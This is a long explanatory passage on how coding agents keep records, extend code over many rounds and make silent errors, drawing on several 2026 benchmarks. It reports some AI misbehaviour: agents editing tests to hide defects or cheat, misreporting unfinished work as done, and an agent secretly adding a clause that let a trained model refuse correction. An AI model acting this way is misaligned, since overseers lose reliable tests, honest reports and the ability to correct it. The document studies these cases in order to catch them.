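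An outdated instruction file is a greater danger than a long one. In Xu and Wu's experiment, described earlier, agents followed outdated instruction files even when the code contradicted them. Xu and Wu wrote those conflicts themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real files become outdated. Agents often change code without updating its documentation, so instruction files probably become outdated too unless updating them is part of the change. A short file is easier to keep correct, and it can hold the rules that apply to every job and name other files to read before particular kinds of work.

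### The same decision, recorded three times

Suppose the officer types this while the agent is changing the setting:

```
Go with 45. Support want 90, but the hospital contract won't
allow that. Leave the help page for now.
```

An hour later the context fills up, and the summary contains one line about it:

```
Raised activity log retention to 45 days in the setting and
its test. All tests pass.
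```

The agent could also have added an entry to a decision log, a file in the project folder:

```
2026-11-16  Keep activity logs for 45 days (was 30)
Reason:     hospital contract, clause 7, allows 60 days at most
Rejected:   90 days, which support wanted for old complaints
Not included: error logs, which stay at 30 days
Postponed:  help page, until the translators revise it in December
Decided by: compliance officer
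Review:     when the contract comes up for renewal in June 2027
```

A few months later, the support manager opens a new session and asks for 90 days. The table shows what the agent could learn from each record.

| Question | Chat remark | Summary line | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the company keep activity logs? | 45 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Would 90 days be allowed? | No | Unknown | No |
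| Would 60 days be allowed? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, under this contract |
| Is "thirty days" on the help page a mistake? | Postponed, with no date | Unknown | Postponed until December |
| When might the answer change? | Unknown | Unknown | June 2027 |

The chat remark contains more than the summary, but the new session doesn't load it, so someone would have to know that the conversation took place and look for it. Checking the summary line against the files would show that it is accurate, but not that it leaves out the part of the remark that the files don't contain.

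With the log entry, the agent can do more than refuse. It can tell the manager that 90 days would breach the contract, offer 60, and name the person who can approve it. The entry also shows that the help page is now overdue. Leth dates every postponed item because one that has waited for months was probably postponed for a reason that no longer applies.

All this depends on the agent reading the log. The instruction file can include a rule to search the log before changing a setting, a policy or a price. The test suggested earlier, which rejects any period over 60 days, would stop the change even if the agent never read the log. But the test would only report a failure, and an agent that didn't know the reason for the limit might change the test.

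### Should the specification be the main artifact?

Some developers go further and treat the specification, a document that describes what the software should do, as the main thing to maintain. People edit the specification, and agents write or rewrite the code to match. The officer would change one sentence about log retention without opening the configuration file.

There are good reasons to keep a written specification. Models do much better when the complete requirements are in one place than when they are spread over a conversation, and a specification survives both compaction and a new session. It can also state exclusions and reasons, which are hard to express in code. The officer, who can't check Python, can check a specification in plain English herself.

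One argument against rewriting code from a specification is that ordinary language leaves many small choices open, such as what time of day the deletion program runs. An agent that writes the code again from scratch may make those choices differently, and other people may already depend on the old ones. A specification that settled every choice would be about as long as the code and as hard to keep consistent. It would also add another copy of each fact that could become outdated.

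Models also can't yet reliably rebuild a large work from its description. PaperBench gives the agent a research paper and its authors' clarifications, and the best scores in Salle and colleagues' main experiment were around 0.6. ProgramBench gives the agent the documentation and a working copy of the program to compare with, but models still don't fully reproduce most programs. A research paper is less precise than a proper specification, and these models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. But a company that discarded working code to rebuild it from a description would be giving up something reliable.

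For now, it seems more sensible to treat the specification as the authority on decisions and limits, and the code as the authority on details. When the specification changes, an agent edits the existing code to match, and tests check that the two agree where they must. The specification can then stay short enough for people to read in full.

### Who keeps the record up to date

Leth has the agent write the record after every session. People who do it by hand tend to skip it after a long, bad session, the kind most worth recording. His notes cover what he decided, the alternatives, what broke and what is still open. Daily notes go into monthly ones, and two other files summarize the last 30 and the last 90 days. The harness loads a very short history at the start of each session, and the agent opens a daily note only when it needs the detail.

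The weakness, as Leth points out, is that the model reports on its own work and may record a success that didn't happen. When it writes up a decision, it can also supply a plausible reason that nobody gave. So the agent should draft the entry right after the decision, while the exact words are still in the context, and whoever made the decision should confirm the reason. Claims that work is finished should include evidence a later reader can check, such as the command the agent ran and its result. Confirming a decision takes the officer a few seconds, but if she had to approve every daily note, she would soon stop reading them.

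Some memory tools manage their notes automatically. OpenDev keeps a "playbook" of short lessons from earlier work, each with a record of whether it has helped or done harm. For every request, it ranks the lessons by a weighted score:

score = 0.5 × effectiveness + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × similarity to the request

The highest-ranked lessons go into the prompt, and another step regularly revises or removes old ones. This works well for advice such as "run the database tests separately", which soon proves useful or useless. It works badly for the hospital's 60-day limit, because that note might go unused for a year and keep falling in the ranking before the one request where it matters. Rules like that belong in the decision log or in a test, where they don't compete for space.

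A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one. Breunig uses the term "context poisoning" for a false statement that a model keeps returning to. His example is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing an old Pokémon game in which the player must give a thirsty guard a drink. The drink is lemonade in the original version and tea in a later remake. The model was playing the original but spent many hours looking for tea, which that version doesn't have.

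That error lasted for part of one game, but an error in a project's record returns in every new session, where it looks like an established fact. If the agent had written that the contract allows 90 days, the agent in the next session would approve the support manager's request, change all four files and perhaps raise the limit in the test to match. It would then add a new entry to record that the company keeps logs for 90 days, as the contract allows. Anyone who later compared the files, the test and the log would find that they all agreed.

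The reference to clause 7 is the best protection against this, because it leads to a source that no agent working in the project folder can rewrite. Anyone who finds a wrong entry should correct it in place, since an agent that finds the old entry in a search may never reach a correction further down. They also need to search for anything based on the wrong entry, as they would after changing the retention period.

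## What happens to code over many rounds of new requirements

A decision log can preserve the reason for the hospital's 60-day limit, but it can't keep the code from becoming harder to change. In the example company, each of the eleven copies of the retention period worked when the agent added it, so a test of that one change would have passed. Researchers have to make an agent extend its own program several times to measure this problem.

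### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a Python program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and has to extend its own program. Benchmarks that replay the history of an existing project can't test how an agent's early design decisions affect its later work, because people made the early decisions in those projects.

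One problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through its first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second version and again for the fifth, while an agent that keeps the code for each language in its own module only has to add new modules. The specification describes the program's inputs and outputs and leaves its internal structure to the agent.

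The agent never sees the tests or their results. Each checkpoint also starts a new session with the files but without the earlier conversation, so the agent has to infer its earlier reasoning from the code. A mistake stays in the program unless the agent happens to find it, whereas in ordinary work a user would report at least some of the bugs.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The team measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion means more of a program's logic ends up in a few complicated functions. Verbosity means the program contains more duplicated or needless code.

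Erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. It is roughly the number of branching points, such as conditions and loops, plus one. The formulas are:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that duplicate other code or match a wasteful pattern / all lines

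For the last measure, the team wrote 137 rules that detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Suppose the company's log program has three functions, and a patch adds an exception for trial accounts to the one that deletes logs.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the settings | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Sends reminders | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
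| Deletes logs, before the patch | 9 | 64 | 9 × 8 = 72 |
| Deletes logs, after the patch | 11 | 81 | 11 × 9 = 99 |

Before the patch, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. After the patch, erosion is 99 / (16 + 30 + 99), or about 0.68. Most of this jump comes from crossing the threshold, because the deletion function already had 61% of the mass before the patch. With a threshold of 8, erosion would have risen only from 0.61 to 0.68, and with a threshold of 12 it would have stayed at 0. Such jumps partly average out in a larger program, but a single reading for a small program means little.

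### What the agents built

The table shows results for six of the models. A checkpoint counts in the first score column if the program passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The second column leaves out the earlier tests, and the third includes only tests of behaviour that the current specification states or shows directly.

| Model | Every test | All new tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
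|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. But the strict score is harsh, because an agent that misses one unusual case at the first checkpoint can fail the same test at every later one. Nearly half the times that GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests, its program still failed an older one. Some of those failures were regressions, and others were old mistakes that nobody had told the agent about.

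The share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its initial level. Accumulated damage to the code may not explain the whole decline, because later specifications may be harder and an agent that crashed scored zero for all remaining checkpoints.

The code got worse in most runs, with erosion rising in 77% of them and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over the next eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. It never moved the repeated steps into a shared function.

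The code grew more verbose mainly because agents copied it. The amount of duplicated code rose by 96% over a run, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. Orlanski had reached a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the benchmark with 93 checkpoints, writing in *agent copy pasta* that agents are "exceptionally lazy" about extending a program and avoid refactoring when they should refactor.

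### Compared with human repositories

For comparison, the team measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories for which the team could measure it, compared with 77% of agent runs.

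The agents' code also got worse faster per step. Erosion grew by 0.0264 per checkpoint for agents and 0.0053 per sampled commit for people, and verbosity grew by 0.0144 for agents and 0.0022 for people. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds major features to a small, new program, while a sampled commit can be a minor fix to a huge, old one. There may also be many other commits between one sampled commit and the next.

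The comparison of levels is more convincing, but it has problems too. The team based some of its rules for wasteful code on complaints about AI-written code, so those rules may miss bad habits that are more common in people. The repositories are also maintained projects, and nobody asked human programmers to solve the same 36 problems under the same conditions. A programmer who received five specifications one at a time, with two hours for each and no test results, might also write untidy code.

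The averages also combine models that differ widely. GPT 5.5's erosion is 1.4 times the human average, while Opus 4.7's is 2.2 times. Both models date from spring 2026, so the results don't cover the models developers were using by the end of the year.

### Does messy code make the next change harder?

In SlopCodeBench, code erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). The strongest correlation was still only −0.136 when the threshold and the weight given to length were varied. These results offer little support, at least over one step, for the usual argument that eroded code makes future changes slower and more likely to go wrong.

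The cost of the next checkpoint correlated weakly with erosion (0.167) and much more strongly with the number of lines in the program (0.502). Larger programs tended to cost more to extend, and knowing how their complexity was distributed helped little in predicting that cost.

Poor structure might still do harm after more than eight checkpoints, or when a requirement affects the whole program. People also have to read the code, and a 240-line function is hard to review whether or not it passes the next tests. But to predict what an agent's next change will cost, it makes sense to count the lines of code before calculating erosion.

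### Asking for better code

In their plain prompt, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent only to implement the specification and keep track of dependencies. They also tried two longer prompts with three OpenAI models. In the anti-slop prompt, they told the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks, deep nesting and similar faults. In the plan-first prompt, they told it to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor.

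| Model | Prompt | Passed every test | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
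| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts improved the code starting at the first checkpoint, but it generally kept getting worse after that, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. An exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code was better at the end of a problem than at the start.

The better start helps more than that result suggests. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository and only slightly more verbose. Its erosion was 0.28 lower than with the plain prompt. At the average rate for all agents, erosion would take about eleven checkpoints to rise by that much, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

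The prompts may have made the programs less correct. Neither raised the strict score for any of the three models, and GPT 5.5 passed every test at 29 checkpoints with the plain prompt but at 18 with the anti-slop prompt. Each score comes from a single run, so part of this difference could be due to chance.

### Requirements that change as well as grow

The new requirements in SlopCodeBench mostly add features. In *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), users also correct or reverse earlier requests. The benchmark has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. The agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout a task, and the tests after each round cover all the requirements that still apply.

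In the longest example, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing data. In round 5, the user changes the method for calculating checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed). In round 10, the user renames the field that stores them. In round 15, the user changes the method for a different set of codes. Even if the agent makes this last edit correctly, it fails if the field name from before round 10 remains anywhere in the output.

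The agent gets four attempts at each task. An attempt ends at the first round in which any test fails, and all later rounds count as failures. A task's score is the share of rounds completed in the attempt that got furthest, and the main score, MT@4, is the average over all 26 tasks.

The second score, SR, measures each round separately. The harness first applies a correct reference solution for all the earlier rounds, and the agent then gets one attempt at the next. The table shows both scores for seven of the 13 models, along with the share of tasks that each model finished in at least one attempt.

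| Model | MT@4 | SR | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0% |

For every model except MiMo, SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from the state of the agent's own files, because agents can often complete the same round when they start from good code.

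### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Stopping at the first failure would create a gap between the two scores even if the agent's earlier code did no harm at all. Suppose Opus 4.7 has a 76.7% chance of passing any round, whatever happened before, and a task has nine rounds, which is close to the average. The expected scores are:

one attempt: (0.767 + 0.767² + … + 0.767⁹) / 9 ≈ 0.33

best of four: the average of 1 − (1 − 0.767ⁱ)⁴ for i = 1 to 9 ≈ 0.69

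So the scoring rule alone would reduce 76.7 to about 33 for one attempt, and three more attempts would raise it to about 69. The observed score of 54.0 is between the two.

The average is above 33 partly because of the extra attempts and partly because tasks differ in difficulty. A model gets full credit for passing every round of an easy task, but once it fails the first round of a hard one, failing the later rounds doesn't lower its score further. Even with one attempt, a mix of easy and hard tasks produces a higher average than nine rounds of equal difficulty.

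Only the shortfall from 69 might reflect damage to the code, and it has other possible causes. The calculation assumes that the four attempts succeed or fail independently, but they clearly don't. In the first round, all four attempts succeeded in 31.4% of the combinations of model and task and all four failed in 53.3%, so the four attempts had the same result in about 85% of combinations. Some of that agreement comes from mixing strong and weak models, but a model that misreads a request once will also often misread it again.

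The first round is also unusually hard because the agent must build a substantial system from scratch. Models passed 52% to 57% of rounds 3 to 8 when they started from the reference solution, but fewer than half of first rounds even with four attempts. Failing the first round fails the whole task under MT@4, but counts as only one failed round out of 227 under SR.

The results for each round don't show damage building up quickly either. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, so the first five rounds are directly comparable.

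| Round | Passed, with four attempts | Share of those that passed the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | – |
| 2 | 36.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 93% |

The middle column has to fall because a failed attempt never continues, so its decline is not evidence that an agent's code becomes steadily harder to extend. Among the agents still going, the chance of passing the next round rose after round 3. These were mostly strong models on tasks that suited them, which could hide some damage to the code.

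Shen and colleagues also report that 57.0% of the failed rounds were solvable from the reference solution, rising to more than 80% beyond round 12. These figures may not be direct evidence that the agents' own code was to blame, because the count seems to include rounds that the agents never tried after failing an earlier one. It has 2,931 failures at round 7, whereas a separate count of trials that ran has only 54 at round 6. A model that fails round 2 of a long task is therefore also counted as failing round 12, and its ability to solve round 12 separately isn't evidence about the code it wrote. At round 1, where there is no earlier code to blame, the figure was 15.0%.

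A fairer test would take an agent's programs that pass every test so far and give the agent the same next request twice, starting once from its own program and once from a reference program. If it did worse with its own, the structure of the code would be the likely reason. SlopCodeBench has no reference programs, and EvoCode-Bench has them but doesn't limit the comparison to programs that pass every earlier test. Orlanski and colleagues also cite *EvoClaw* (2026), which links agents' work across 98 milestones and where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

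### How weak and strong agents fail

The six weakest models in EvoCode-Bench usually failed early, with 57.4% of their failed attempts ending in the first fifth of the task. The three strongest models had 14.4% of their failures in the first fifth and 19.1% in the last fifth.

In every group, the most common failure by far was not implementing something the user had asked for. The other causes depended on how far the agents got. When the strongest models failed at round 2, the cause was a regression in 35% of cases (about six of only 17). When the middle group failed at round 5, 23% of cases (about five of only 22) involved old behaviour that the user had replaced but the agent had left in the program.

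Shen and colleagues point out that weak agents may be just as bad at these things but fail too early for it to show. A team that switches to a better model could therefore see fewer failures in total but more regressions among those that remain.

Changing a requirement was harder than adding one. In the first three rounds, with four attempts, agents passed 43.2% of rounds that added features, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that overturned an earlier assumption. The difference disappeared in rounds 4 to 6, perhaps because only the stronger agents were left. In the example company, changing the period from 30 days to 45 is a correction, while letting each customer choose a different period would overturn the assumption that one period applies to everyone.

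### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Both benchmarks run tests to check whether a program works. *FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change into their codebase. Developers from 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

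Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. Such a change scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Besides ordinary tests, the grading includes a check that the change stays within scope and a style review by a language model. The agent's own tests also have to fail on the original code, because a test that passes without the fix doesn't test it.

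Code that works now can cause an inconsistency later. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, it printed the first line through the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output. The output looks the same for now, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. This is the same mistake as copying the retention period into new code when a setting for it already exists.

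Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than the previous version, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The open model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on the previous version to 28 on this one.

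In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of its changes that cleared every blocker must be at least that high, because no change can score more than 100%, and it may be much higher. The score is therefore not the exact share of changes that maintainers would accept.

FrontierCode doesn't measure what happens over many rounds. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes each task in the previous version as a single issue in an existing repository, and version 2.0 largely keeps the same method. The agent therefore starts from code that people have maintained and never has to build on its own earlier changes. But the scores suggest that even the best models often make changes that a careful maintainer wouldn't accept. Without such a maintainer, the next round would start from those changes.

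### Code quality in real projects

Real projects have reviewers, which the long-running benchmarks lack. Orlanski and colleagues cite research in which reviewers routinely removed unnecessary functions from changes that agents proposed. With that kind of review, a codebase's quality may decline more slowly than that of the programs in SlopCodeBench.

The team also looked for a change in its human repositories after January 2024, as AI assistance was becoming common. Across all sampled commits, median erosion was 0.278 before that date and 0.319 after it. But the later commits include newer projects, which may differ for other reasons. Among the 321 repositories with at least three sampled commits both before and after the date, the median increase within a repository was only 0.014 for erosion and 0.002 for verbosity. Erosion rose in 59% of these repositories and verbosity rose in 55%.

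Orlanski and colleagues describe this shift as far below what an agent adds in a single checkpoint, which is true for verbosity but not for erosion, where the rise of 0.014 is about half of the 0.0264 that agents added per checkpoint. The rise still can't be attributed to AI, because the team didn't know which repositories used AI tools or when they started, and code tends to erode as it ages anyway. At the usual human rate of 0.0053 per sampled commit, three commits would be enough to produce the whole increase.

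To separate the effect of agents from the effect of code getting older, a study would need to record when each team adopted agents and compare those teams with similar ones that didn't. It should also measure how long later changes took and how many bugs they caused, because SlopCodeBench's results show that a worse erosion score doesn't necessarily lead to more failures.

### When to refactor

Refactoring between rounds is the traditional remedy for this kind of decline. The closest test of it is the plan-first prompt, which included a refactoring step at the end of every checkpoint. Erosion was 0.10 to 0.21 lower than with the plain prompt, so refactoring may have helped the structure. But the anti-slop prompt, which had no refactoring step, reduced erosion more with all three models. With plan-first, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but the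 share that passed every test fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points. These results are evidence that the prompt made the code tidier, but not that it made changes more reliable. Shen and colleagues suggest restarting from a clean copy of the project, but they didn't test that.

Refactoring has its own risks. Agents often change the central code but miss other code that needs to change, as they did in the refactoring tests described earlier. Orlanski and colleagues also cite studies in which repeated refinement introduced defects that tests didn't catch.

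A simple calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of updating any one copy of the retention period correctly. It will update all eleven copies correctly with probability

0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80

If it first refactors the program so that the number is in one place, it has to edit the same eleven places once, with the same 80% chance of success. After that, each change to the period has a 98% chance of success. Refactoring therefore lowers the chance of getting everything right from 80% to 78% if the period changes once, but raises it from 64% to 77% if the period changes twice.

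The 98% figure is invented, and the calculation probably undervalues refactoring. A refactoring shouldn't change what the program does, so the agent can check it by running the old and new versions on the same data and comparing the results. That check doesn't work for a change that is supposed to alter the output.

The best time to refactor is probably just before a change that would otherwise require the same edit in many places, if another change of that kind is likely. Refactoring earlier means guessing which parts will change, and an agent that guesses wrong adds unnecessary layers of code. The refactoring should be a separate change from the new feature, so that any difference it makes to the program's output indicates a mistake.

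Before merging the eleven copies, someone also has to explain the two exceptions. One may be a promise to a customer and the other a copy that an agent forgot to update. If the decision log doesn't mention either, the officer has to find out which is which, because merging would give both the same number.

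## Catching silent errors and undoing them

An agent that merges eleven copies of a retention period into one setting may get one of them wrong and still report success. The program keeps running, and months can pass before a customer asks why her logs disappeared early. Some checks for such errors take a computer a few milliseconds and others take a person an afternoon, so it makes sense to run the fast ones on every edit and save the slow ones for what the fast ones can't check.

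### One edit and eight checks

Suppose the example company lists its 200 customers in a text file, with a row for each customer's number, name, retention period and monthly fee. The officer asks an agent to change the period for customer C-117 from 30 days to 45. The model rewrites the whole file. It makes the change correctly but leaves out customer C-164. The diff has three lines:

```
- C-117,Alder Clinic,30,1200
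+ C-117,Alder Clinic,45,1200
- C-164,Hart and Sons,30,850
```

The table lists the checks roughly from least to most effort. The last column covers a different error, in which the model keeps C-164 but changes its fee from 850 to 580.

| Check | Row for C-164 missing | Fee for C-164 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diff limited to C-117's period | Catches it | Catches it |
| Number of rows | Catches it (199) | Misses it |
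| Sum of all fees | Catches it (850 too low) | Catches it (270 too low) |
| Parser and schema | Miss it | Miss it |
| Tests | Catch it if one depends on C-164 | Catch it if one depends on that fee |
| Edit run backwards | Catches it | Catches it |
| Second model | Depends on what it receives | Depends on what it receives |
| Human reader | Depends on what she looks at | Depends on what she looks at |

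A program can carry out the first check without understanding the table. Before the edit, someone specifies which rows and columns may change, and the program rejects any other difference. This works well for a single cell, but a request to make the privacy policy friendlier doesn't specify which words may change. Even a diff confined to the right paragraph can contain a wrong sentence. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that models revising human-written essays significantly altered their meaning even when told to make only grammar edits.

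A program can count rows, headings, citations or functions before and after an edit without anyone having to define a region. A count would have exposed the research reports that came back with no citations. Sums catch some errors that counts miss, which is why accountants compare a column's total before and after processing it. Two errors can still cancel out, and an edit that is supposed to add rows needs an expected count in advance.

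A parser checks that the file is well formed, and a schema adds rules such as "the retention period is a whole number from 1 to 60". Together they would reject a missing comma or a retention period of 450, but they would accept a file that was missing one of its 200 customer rows if the other 199 were correct. The schema would catch the missing customer if it also required a row for every customer in the contracts file.

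A test written for this edit would check that C-117 now has 45 days, and it would pass. The useful tests are older ones, such as one that checks that last month's invoices still add up. They look irrelevant to a change in log retention, and an agent that runs only the tests near its edit will skip them.

Running the edit backwards means changing 45 back to 30 and comparing the result with the original. For one cell, this only repeats what the diff already shows. It becomes useful when an edit should change nearly every line, such as splitting the table into a file for each fee level. A diff would then list 200 differences, all expected, but merging the files again, as in DELEGATE-52, and comparing the result with the original would reveal a lost row. A script should do the merging where possible, because a model could make a new mistake.

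### Tests that the agent can rewrite

A passing test is weak evidence that the code is correct if the agent changed the test. In the first example, the agent had to change it because the old test required 30 days. But if the old test was right, changing it to match the code hides an error.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents whose notes came from earlier, harmless work, where changing a test's expected value had been the correct repair. The researchers then gave them code with real defects in its safeguards. For one of these defects, agents from five models altered the tests to hide it in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of the 15 runs without them. Across all the defects, 79% of the tests altered to hide a defect still made the same call but now expected the faulty result.

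The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. The share of runs in which agents edited the tests rose from 18% to 36%. These experiments deliberately tempted agents to cheat, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary projects. But they show that a useful lesson in a memory file can become harmful in the next job.

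The harness can guard against this by keeping the old tests where the agent can't change them and running both the old and new tests. After the officer's change to 45 days, exactly one old test should fail, and she can approve its new value. If three fail, the agent has changed something else.

Agents often report their own work accurately, but this varies with the agent and the situation. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares what 14 combinations of model and harness changed on disk with what they reported afterwards. Each task had a hidden check and a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to rule out occasional false reports in a long project, even from the combinations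 that made none.

### Why to check after every edit

Later edits build on earlier ones, including the wrong ones. Suppose nobody notices that C-164 is missing. The next edit adds a new customer, so the table has 200 rows again and a row count at the end of the day would pass. A third edit adds up the fees for the annual report, and a fourth writes a sentence about falling revenue. By then the table, the total and the sentence all agree, so restoring the row would make the total and the sentence wrong.

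If an error is equally likely in any of n edits, the average number of edits that follow it is

(n − 1) / 2

In a job of 50 edits, that is about 25 edits that could have used the damaged version, and someone has to find out which ones did. Checking after the first edit means reading only three lines of diff, while checking at the end means finding the same missing row among the intended changes from all 50 edits.

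Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes a case in which a check came too late. He was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. The agent added a clause he hadn't asked for, allowing a model to decline changes it found abhorrent. He ran the experiment, and the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however much of the material it had seen. The agent did not tell him that it had added the clause until he pressed it for a reason. It then said that it had done so on 27 November, and that no reason appeared in its notes or the transcript. Lundqvist calls his evidence "highly anecdotal", but a diff of the instructions would have shown the added clause before the run, and reading it would have taken far less effort than the run did.

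It is better to check at the end of each complete change, before the next begins, than after every tool call, because a project can be legitimately broken halfway through a change. If an agent renames a setting in eleven files, the tests will fail until it has updated the last one. Diffs, counts and schema checks can run every time, and so can tests if they are quick. A person can review several changes together if each has its own diff.

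### How much a second model catches

A second model can read every edit and judge things that a program can't, such as whether a sentence still means the same thing, but its judgement is imprecise. The best general-purpose judge in DELEGATE-52 agreed only moderately with the purpose-built measures, and a quarter of READU's reports of outdated documentation were false alarms.

Comparing two answers from the same model can also confirm a mistake, and a reviewing model from another company may make the same one. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studies coding agents that submit wrong patches without any sign of doubt. GPT-5 submitted a patch for every task but resolved only 44% of them. Gemini submitted patches for 70% and resolved 50%, so how often an agent submits a patch is a poor guide to how often it is right. When a model failed consistently on a task, its patches closely resembled one another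 because it kept misreading the task in the same way. Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks, including eight that no model resolved.

False alarms matter because most edits are fine. Suppose 2% of edits contain a silent error, and a reviewing model catches 80% of those but also objects to 5% of good edits. In 1,000 edits it would find

0.80 × 20 = 16 real errors

and raise

0.05 × 980 = 49 false alarms

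So only about a quarter of the reviewer's objections would be right, and it would still miss four errors. These figures are invented, but when errors are rare, even a fairly accurate reviewer can easily produce mostly false alarms, and people soon start to dismiss its objections.

The reviewer will probably do better with a narrow question and the right material. With the request and the diff, it can list every change that the request doesn't explain. The new customer table alone wouldn't show that C-164 had ever existed. The reviewer shouldn't receive the first agent's explanation, which may lead it to accept a wrong reading of the request. A model isn't needed where a row count or a comparison of numbers answers the question exactly.

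### What people overlook

A human reader can recognise errors that no program has been written to detect, such as a promise the company never made. But the officer tends to look for the change she asked for, and can easily miss that a 200-row table has lost a row.

People also readily follow an agent when its choice looks reasonable. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst made five decisions between two defensible options, such as measuring the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts. The analysts followed the agent's preference on almost all decisions, and about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation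 as more their own idea than the AI's.

Both options were acceptable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people miss an actual error. The result still matters for a decision log. An entry marked "Decided by: compliance officer" may record a choice that the agent made and the officer didn't question. The record is more likely to be true if the agent has to list the alternatives before the officer chooses.

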